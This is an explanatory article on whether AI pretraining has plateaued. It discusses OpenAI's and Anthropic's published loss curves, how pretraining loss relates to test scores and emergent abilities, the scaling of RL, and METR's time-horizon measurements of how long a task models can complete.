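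Companies now train small models on far more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run, both for customers and during RL. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) say that leading models exceed the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters by up to 100 times. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, the same 10²⁶ operations need about 180 trillion tokens, well over half the stock. The shortage is therefore real for companies that want small, cheap models, though those willing to build bigger models would reach it much later.

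Developers can also reuse text or generate it. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, and that further repeats helped less and less. Patel and Han note that laboratories use a great deal of synthetic data, which is text written by models, but they didn't test whether it can replace more human writing. If it can't, they think the main source of progress in pretraining will stall, because the supply of human text online is limited and so is how well anyone can curate it. They say they have no particular reason to expect this.

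### What the laboratories replied

Amodei answered the critics in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, published on 11 November 2024, between the reports by The Information and Bloomberg. He accepted that developers might run out of data, or that models might stop improving for a reason no one had identified. But he said he had heard such warnings for ten years. People had said that models could learn grammar but not meaning, and then that they could produce a coherent sentence but not a coherent paragraph. Each time, researchers had found a way round the obstacle or scaling had removed it. He expected synthetic data and training in reasoning to overcome the shortage of text.

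This argument also extrapolates from a trend, the failure of past objections. That record is a good reason to be slow to believe the next objection, but it can't show that the next one is wrong. The earlier critics made claims about what a neural network could learn in principle, while Villalobos and colleagues estimated a stock of text that can be used up.

Sam Altman replied on X that same week, "there is no wall". A year later Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited much of the improvement in Gemini 3 to pretraining, and said the gain over the previous version was as big as any his team had seen. Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that scaling up pretraining was still bringing gains, and that RL showed a similar pattern. All three help run companies that sell models, which gives them an interest in optimism, and none of them published pretraining loss figures. Outsiders had to decide whether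 to believe them or a former colleague, who had an interest in a change of direction.

### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from the simple process of training a compressor on a very large body of data. Predicting and compressing are equivalent, because a program that can guess most of a text needs to store only its mistakes. Pachocki therefore regards loss as the best single guide to the pace of progress, and he published the figures even though they would show rivals where OpenAI stood. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on loss, until they can better understand and monitor their models. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity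 as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that this proposal is good but weaker than other ways of slowing development.

OpenAI measured the loss of each base model (the model after pretraining and before RL) on the same code from its private codebase. Public text tends to leak into training sets, where a model can memorise it, and private code is easier to keep out. OpenAI had used the same kind of test to forecast GPT-4's loss in 2023.

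Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904. The very large but unpopular GPT-4.5 reached 0.876, and GPT-5.5 scored about the same in 2026. The loss then dropped to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. These losses mean that GPT-4o typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, GPT-6.2 Astra about 47%, and the unreleased model 48%.

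METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to these points, leaving out the unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, 2026) finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Other reasonable ways of fitting the trend give ratios between 4 and 10.

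The November 2024 reports about OpenAI were evidently right. The company's base models barely improved between 2023 and the end of 2025, apart from one expensive exception. But people who concluded that pretraining had reached a natural limit were wrong, because OpenAI went far below that supposed limit within a year.

Straight-line forecasters would have missed this too. Extending a line through OpenAI's losses from 2022 to 2025 would have predicted a fall of about 0.017 in the nine months after February 2026. METR's second line falls by about 0.117 in that time, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. The forecast would have been too pessimistic because the trend steepened, whereas warnings about extrapolation usually concern trends that flatten and leave the forecaster too optimistic.

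These figures also allow a rough second look at GPT-4.5. Since OpenAI has reached a loss of 0.732 on this code, the irreducible loss can't be higher than that, so at least 0.172 of GPT-4o's loss was avoidable. GPT-4.5 removed 0.028 of it. If the avoidable part shrinks with compute as it did in the Chinchilla study, an improvement of that size would take at most about three times the compute. That would be a normal return if GPT-4.5 used three times as much compute as GPT-4o and a poor one if it used ten times as much, but OpenAI has never published the ratio. The calculation also applies exponents from web text to code, and it assumes that the irreducible loss was the same for the data OpenAI had in 2025 as for the data it has now. According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki lists the unknown irreducible loss among the difficulties with using loss as a measure.

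### Anthropic's loss curve

Jared Kaplan responded on 4 December with the losses of Anthropic's models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it leaves out what the model learns during RL. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve and reveals three powerful internal models"), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, gives the values from his chart.

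| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

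From March 2023 to April 2026 the loss fell by about 0.020 a year. If the unreleased model is included, it fell at about 0.043 a year between April and November 2026, roughly twice as fast. Among released models the recent rate is at most about one and a half times the old one, so the evidence for an acceleration at Anthropic depends heavily on the unreleased model. It may also depend on how the chart assigns dates. A company usually finishes a model some time before releasing it, so an internal model can appear earlier on the chart than it would have if the company had waited to release it.

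METR reached a similar view when it updated its analysis. According to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This is partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

That makes Amodei's claim more credible. He told Patel in early 2026 that pretraining was still bringing gains, and Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 to 0.250 between February 2025 and that April. But three successive Claude models had the same loss during the months when Bloomberg's sources were complaining, so an employee who felt in November 2024 that progress had stalled had reason to.

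### Why the heights cannot be compared

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the companies' loss curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Anthropic's lowest loss is 0.225 and OpenAI's is 0.732, but because of these differences, the figures don't show that Anthropic's models predict text three times as well.

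Units alone could produce a gap this large. If a model's average loss is 0.90 per token and its tokens average four characters, the same predictions give a loss of 0.225 per character. The choice of text matters as much. Computer code is full of brackets, repeated names and standard phrases that a model can predict almost perfectly, while a novel or a page of medical notes is much harder to predict. A company may therefore report a low loss simply because it chose predictable text.

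Comparing the shapes of the two companies' loss curves also takes some care, because a fall of 0.02 a year is a much bigger proportional change from 0.3 than from 0.9. Anthropic's loss fell by 20% between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview. OpenAI's fell by 16% between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, with nearly all of the drop in 2026. Percentages remove the difference in units, but each text also has its own irreducible loss, which neither company knows. If half of Anthropic's remaining loss is irreducible and only a tenth of OpenAI's is, then the same percentage fall would mean Anthropic had removed a much larger share of the loss it could reduce.

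### Is the break in 2026 real?

Several people have suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from the way the company measured it. One possible problem is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A tokenizer that cuts the same code into fewer, longer tokens raises the average loss per token even if the model predicts the code equally well. If 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.90 become 950 tokens, the average rises to 0.947. That increase of 0.047 is more than two years of progress at OpenAI's old rate. An uncorrected change could therefore have hidden real improvement in 2024, making the flat part of the curve too flat. It couldn't have caused the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

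Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has objected to measuring loss on code. Recent models have trained on a larger share of code than earlier ones, so their loss on code would fall even if they were no better at predicting anything else. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, but he notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight models, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, on nine collections of text newer than the models' training data. Three were web text, three were code, and three were a mixture of other material. Losses on the three kinds of text were closely correlated, and his main results changed little depending on which kind he used. He is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. It may not, since a company that sells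 programming tools has good reason to train heavily on code, especially code in its own engineers' style.

Anthropic's curve comes from a different company and different data. The loss seems to have fallen faster there too, which makes it less likely that a quirk of OpenAI's test produced the whole effect. But a doubling at Anthropic is weak support for a sevenfold increase at OpenAI. METR's estimate also rests on about a dozen points and on a break that the researchers located using the same data.

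*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more mundane explanation of the break, assuming the measurements are correct. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied all the improvements it had accumulated in the meantime, and then ran a few larger training runs on computers it had already bought. GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud, about long enough for one more big run. The writer doesn't insist that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

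If that is right, METR's first slope is below OpenAI's natural rate of progress because the company wasn't yet using what it knew, and the second is above it because the company was catching up. Averaged over the whole period since GPT-3.5, the fall is between 0.04 and 0.05 a year. Anyone who extends the steeper second slope into 2027 is assuming either that OpenAI has another two years of unused research or that something, such as AI models doing part of the work, has permanently sped up its progress. The next few models should help to tell these apart, because if OpenAI was only catching up, its progress will slow once it has caught up.

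### More compute, or better use of it?

Both companies published trends over calendar time, which show that pretraining kept improving. This settles the simplest form of the dispute, and *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) reasonably draws the same conclusion from OpenAI's chart. But the charts don't show how much compute each improvement took, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 could reflect a hundred times more compute or better data with no extra compute.

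Progress plotted against time can also slow because a lab chooses to delay training. 机器之心 reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The delay will slightly flatten Anthropic's loss curve over time, but it will not change the return to compute.

On the day that Kaplan published the loss curve, Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) links to the original posts and to McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes RL as well as pretraining. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, released in July 2025.

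McCandlish wrote "most" and gave no figure for any particular model. In a comment under the LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov observes that the statement would still be true if the largest models (Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5) had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those models have the lowest losses in the table, so Anthropic may have reached those losses in the old way, by using more compute, while its smaller models stayed below 10²⁶.

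McCandlish and Kaplan both disagree. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese news report, McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms and thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. He said this while arguing that laws covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would miss some very capable ones. In 机器之心's account, Kaplan adds that algorithms have improved so fast that a model's loss is now a much better guide to its ability than its total training compute. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

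This differs sharply from 2020, when Kaplan's own graph made the size of the training run seem to be what mattered. If the compute per run hardly grew, most of the fall in Anthropic's loss came from other sources, and the curve is weak evidence about how much ten times more compute would have lowered the loss. The curve doesn't much support the critics either, because they said that pretraining was running out of room for improvement, and it improved anyway, apparently at low cost.

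### Separating data from algorithms

"Better algorithms" often means everything except compute, including better data. Patel and Han tried to separate the effects of algorithms and data by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text typical of that year. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The 2019 text collection contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that people had shared on Reddit. The 2025 collection drew on scrapes of the whole web, and its makers had trained a classifier to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. They then trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations.

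Loss couldn't be used to compare these models, because a model does best on text like the text it trained on. The comparison used ten fairly easy tests instead, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest budget, six years of better data were worth 12.0 times the compute, and six years of better recipes were worth 3.7 times. The two kinds of progress hardly affected each other. Adding their separate effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores, so a model could benefit from new data with an old recipe, or from a new recipe with old data. Multiplying the two gains gives about 44 times, so a given amount of compute became nearly twice as useful each year.

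The largest of these runs used ten million times fewer operations than a run of 10²⁶. Patel and Han warn that the results may look different at full size, for two reasons. First, small models have little capacity, so the quality of their training text matters a great deal, while a very large model can absorb a lot of poor text and still learn from the good. Second, many advances in model design don't help small runs because they are meant to prevent failures in large ones, where the numbers inside the network can explode or vanish, or the chips can run out of memory. Experiments too small for older designs to fail therefore don't measure the benefit of these advances.

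*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT published in November 2025, shows how large this effect can be. Earlier researchers had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed the main innovations of that period from small models, one at a time, and found that together they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations they found in the literature added less than another tenfold gain, which left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

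Gundlach and his colleagues found most of the missing gain when they varied the scale. Transformers have a different scaling exponent from LSTMs, the networks they replaced, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. When the researchers extrapolated their measurements to the scale of the leading models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

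That makes it hard to say how much progress came from compute and how much from algorithms. A steeper exponent helps little until someone spends heavily on compute, and heavy spending achieves less without it. Patel and Han's figures of 12.0 and 3.7 are therefore measurements at one scale, not shares of the progress between GPT-2 and GPT-6.2. They still give a reason to take the data limit seriously, because if better text was the main source of gains, further progress depends on how much more the text can improve.

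The pace of progress also depends on who does the research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that many past improvements in training data came from trial and error that AI systems could do themselves, such as filtering the text in a new way, training a small model on it and seeing whether it scores higher. McCandlish likewise expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little. Either development would lower the loss faster, but that would not mean that an extra unit of compute in a single run reduces the loss more than it used to.

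### What would settle the question

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would make it much easier to judge whether compute explains GPT-6.2's lower loss. If GPT-6.2 took a hundred times the compute of GPT-5.2, the improvement would look like the effect of the scaling law, but if it took only twice as much, other factors would explain it. The models would still differ in data and algorithms, so a line through the points would combine the return to compute with the effects of those differences.

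To isolate the return to compute, a laboratory would have to hold data and algorithms constant. It could train models with its complete 2022 recipe, including the data, at five or six compute budgets, each ten times the last, and then repeat the process with its 2026 recipe. If it plotted loss against compute, the slope of each recipe's line would give the return to compute, and the gap between the lines would give the value of four years of better data and algorithms at each scale. Returns would have fallen if the 2026 line were shallower than the 2022 line after subtracting the irreducible loss, or if the largest 2026 models had a higher loss than expected from a curve fitted to the smaller ones.

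The full experiment would be expensive, since the last run on each line would cost nearly as much as a real product. Laboratories have probably already done most of the runs on the second line. If OpenAI forecast the losses of GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 from smaller models, as it did for GPT-4, it could publish each model's predicted and actual loss, along with its compute as a multiple of GPT-4's. If GPT-4.5's loss matched the prediction, that would refute the criticism made of pretraining in 2024, while a loss well above the prediction would strongly support it.

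The companies would also need to test their models on the same text, written after all the models had finished training, and to measure loss per character so that differences between tokenizers didn't affect the results. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could put together a collection of such text fairly easily. Outsiders can start without the companies' help, because Ivanov already has comparable losses for 19 downloadable models, and many developers of such models publish the number of parameters and training tokens, from which anyone can estimate the compute. Plotting loss against compute, with a separate line for each developer's family of models, would at least show whether returns have fallen among downloadable models.

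## Does a lower loss tell us what a model will be able to do?

Two models trained on the same body of text to the same loss usually do about equally well on tests, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more of it. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, cite three studies that found this. So loss does tell us something about ability. But to forecast a test score, we also need to know how much a given drop in loss will raise it and what the RL stage will add afterwards.

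### From loss to test scores

Lourie and his co-authors went back to a study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models on several well-known collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. In the best case, the scores follow a simple formula:

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

Here a, b and c are constants that researchers fit separately for each task. Where the formula holds, a few small models are enough to predict how a large one will do. It held closely for 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. On the rest, as the loss fell, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped about, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising suddenly.

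Some of these failures come from how the experiments were set up. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, another group's models showed no trend because their losses were all too similar, while Gadre's covered a wider range and did show one. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in Gadre's study but followed a clean line in the other, which offered more answer choices. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may make such predictions reliable, just as they made training neural networks reliable. Until then, a trend that fits one laboratory's results well may not fit another's.

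The text used to measure the loss matters too. Gadre's group trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes code. When loss was measured on C4, both sets of models fell on the same line relating loss to performance on HellaSwag, the common-sense test. When loss was measured on code, the C4 models did much better on HellaSwag than expected from their loss. Presumably training on RedPajama had made the other models better at predicting code, which is little help with common sense. This result supports Toby Ord's objection to judging models by their loss on code, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do.

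Five months later a group at Apple came to a much more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted their scores on twelve popular tests directly from compute:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

OpenAI had used almost the same formula to forecast GPT-4's programming score. The Apple group rescaled accuracy on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counted as zero. They then fitted the constants to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

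Krajewski and colleagues predicted accuracy without using the loss. They argue that predicting the loss from compute, and then accuracy from the loss, compounds the errors of the two steps. Their study is therefore good evidence that ability follows scale, but weaker evidence that it follows loss.

The two studies conflict less than a reader might expect from their titles. For these predictions, the Apple group kept the mixture of text fixed, always used 20 tokens per parameter, and excluded runs that scored within 5 points of guessing from the fit. Lourie's group included models trained on different text and tasks that small models had hardly begun to learn. A developer who changes only the training budget can apparently predict the next larger model's scores on common tests, but an outsider who knows only that a company's loss has fallen can predict much less.

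Average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than performance on one. Gadre and colleagues found that average error followed the loss closely, even though error on most of the individual tasks did not, because some of the variation in individual tasks cancels out. This fits Amodei's comparison with the weather, but an average is of limited use to someone who wants to know about one dangerous or valuable skill.

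### Are sudden abilities real?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, called these sudden rises emergent abilities. They defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. One example was judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the test on which GPT-3 had done no better than chance. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3 failed because it was designed to process text only from left to right. But PaLM, a Google model with the same kind of design and three times the parameters, did better than chance.

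Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. If each digit is equally likely to be right, independently of the others, then:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
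| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right one stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave GPT-3 partial credit in arithmetic, its improvement looked gradual instead of sudden. Larger test sets also showed that small models were right slightly more often than chance; the original tests were too short to show this. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

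So the jumps don't come from something mysterious happening inside the model at a certain size. They still matter, because the strict score is often the important one. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a customer who tried the model last year without success will notice when it starts to work. Partial credit helps forecasters because they can see progress in the left column while the right one is still near zero.

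Some jumps remain after the change of scoring. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on several tests, models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a particular threshold, even under a smooth score. Schaeffer and other colleagues later described a further problem with multiple-choice questions. A model can give the right answer a steadily higher probability and still choose wrongly if the probability of one wrong answer rises faster. Loss measures only the probability of the text that appeared, so it doesn't show when this will happen.

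Predicting when an ability will first appear remains unsolved. The Apple group left out runs that scored close to random guessing, so their method, like OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, can track an ability only after it has begun to show.

### Equal loss, different ability

Companies sell models that have been through RL, which pretraining loss doesn't cover. When Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December 2026, he included scores on a capability index to show how much the loss leaves out. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit") reports the OpenAI models' scores. The Sonnet scores below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) ("Research from Anthropic"), on a Japanese site whose articles Claude writes.

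| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Losses can be compared within each company but not between the two. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. o3's loss was only 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, but it scored 22 points higher because OpenAI had trained it with RL to reason at length. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

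These scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed. It uses item response theory, a method from exam design, to estimate an ability for every model and a difficulty for every test that together best fit all the results. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, mostly internal ones. Outsiders therefore can't check it, and a different choice of tests could favour reasoning models less. But in OpenAI's own science and mathematics results, o3-mini, a reasoning model, also scored higher than GPT-4.5.

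The three Sonnets in the table have the same loss, so comparing them mostly shows the effect of what Anthropic did after pretraining. It doesn't show that pretraining is unimportant. To measure the value of a lower loss, a company would have to give the same RL to two base models with different losses. There is some evidence that loss and ability still move together at the frontier. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's unreleased November model, which has the company's lowest loss, also scored well above Fable 5.2 on the index.

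A capable model can have a high loss. Kaplan argues that a developer could change its training methods, at almost no cost, to make the measured loss worse without making the model worse. Companies would have a reason to do this under the policy he had in mind, which would limit how low a model's loss could go. 凤凰网 also reports that he worries such a limit would push companies towards more RL, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour.

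Loss and ability have also moved at different speeds over time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat for most of the faster period, so someone watching only the loss would have thought that progress had stopped.

### Trend lines in the RL stage

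Straight-line trends also appear in RL. In 2021 Andy Jones, working alone, trained programs to play Hex, a board game simpler than Go. He plotted their strength against compute on a logarithmic axis, measuring strength by Elo rating, which is also used in chess and reflects how often one player beats another. The lines were remarkably straight, and a program with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two thirds of their games. Kaplan showed the graph in his 2025 talk and said Jones had perhaps a single graphics chip. Kaplan thought the field had been too slow to notice that RL scaled in this way.

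Jones's trend lines also leveled off, because Hex has a perfect strategy and a program that already plays perfectly can't improve its rating with more training. Programs needed more compute to reach perfect play on larger boards.

Amodei made a similar claim about language models in early 2026, when he told Patel that scores on mathematics contests rise log-linearly with the length of RL training, and that Anthropic sees the same on a wide variety of other tasks. Log-linear means that each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of points. A score out of 100 can't keep rising like that forever, so the practical question is where it begins to flatten.

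Devvrit Khatri and colleagues tried to measure this in October 2025, in a study at Meta and several universities that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

score = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the score before RL, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on RL, M is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, B is 1, and M is 3. The table compares the curve with a straight line through its first three points.

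| RL compute | S-shaped curve | Log-linear forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% |
| 9 | 50% | 50% |
| 27 | 56% | 60% |
| 81 | 59% | 70% |

Anyone who had stopped at 9 would have seen a perfect log-linear trend. But Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the early part of a run and correctly predicted how it would continue up to 100,000 hours of chip time. They also found that many popular refinements made RL faster without raising its ceiling, whereas a larger base model raised it.

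Amodei can still be right about the frontier, because a ceiling applies only to one model, one method and one set of problems. When a company writes harder problems or starts from a better base model, it begins a new curve. Progress then depends on how quickly it can produce new training tasks. Kaplan called this the worst case for AI progress in his 2025 talk. People would keep building more complicated tasks and "turn the crank", and he thought enough money was at stake that they would do so if they had to. He hoped to make the process cheaper by having AI models judge work in progress. Without that, a model learning to do a professor's job would get no feedback until the tenure decision, six or seven years in.

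### Measuring ability in hours

Test scores have a top, and an index has no natural unit. METR tried to avoid both problems by measuring tasks in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, paid skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed them. They then gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve for each model:

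chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. These lengths are measured in human time, and the model usually finishes much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model can succeed reliably at some tasks of that length and fail reliably at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

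Kwa's group reported in March 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the measurement with more tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published another update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The doubling time given below for the November update comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

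| Measurement | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months |

Doubling every seven months is about a threefold increase a year, and doubling every 3.6 months is about a tenfold increase. The horizon was around 4 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Faisal reports that by November 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

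One explanation for the faster pace is that companies were rapidly moving compute into RL, which they can do only once. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, when RL would already account for a sizeable share of spending. The November figure shows little sign of a slowdown so far.

### How far to trust the horizons

Critics have attacked both the position of METR's line and its slope. The position is uncertain. In January 2026 METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, said the tests were nearly too easy to distinguish the best models. Two months later METR warned that any figure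 above 16 hours was unreliable, and the November update added much longer tasks.

The slope has held up better. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis without treating the human times as exact. In one variation, a plausible systematic error in those times made every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, since an error that affects all models equally shifts the line without tilting it. The post leaves open whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look too short and could change the slope.

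A more basic doubt is whether the time a task takes a human is the right scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

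Between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, models crossed the part of METR's time-horizon scale where gains came easily, so the scale could explain some of the recent acceleration. It can't explain all of it, because horizons also doubled every 3.7 months above that range. METR's January figures put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, at 320 minutes.

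The most serious criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy. They come with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check, the same conditions in which RL works best. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

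A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 18 months at the recent pace, so if that gap stayed constant, it would mean little more than a delay. But Naam also finds the gap widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months at one company is a short record, but slower growth would matter far more than a lower starting point, especially to people who use these horizons to forecast dates.

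METR now tests work that is harder to score. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But they are improving on these harder tasks too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Those ratings don't give a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

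### Why would slow gains in loss lengthen tasks so fast?

After Kaplan's 2025 talk, someone in the audience asked why the length of tasks models could complete had grown exponentially, when in the scaling laws exponential growth in compute brings only slow, steady progress. "I don't know," Kaplan said. He guessed that long tasks depend on noticing mistakes and correcting them. Doing so once or twice more might take only a small gain in intelligence, yet it could let the model get twice as far before it got stuck. He added that these were "just words" and that the questioner's guess was as good as his.

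Arithmetic supports part of the guess. Suppose a task has many steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99% of steps right has even odds of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same odds on a task twice as long, and at 99.9%, on one of nearly 700 steps. A gain too small to notice on an ordinary test can therefore make a large difference to an agent that works for hours.

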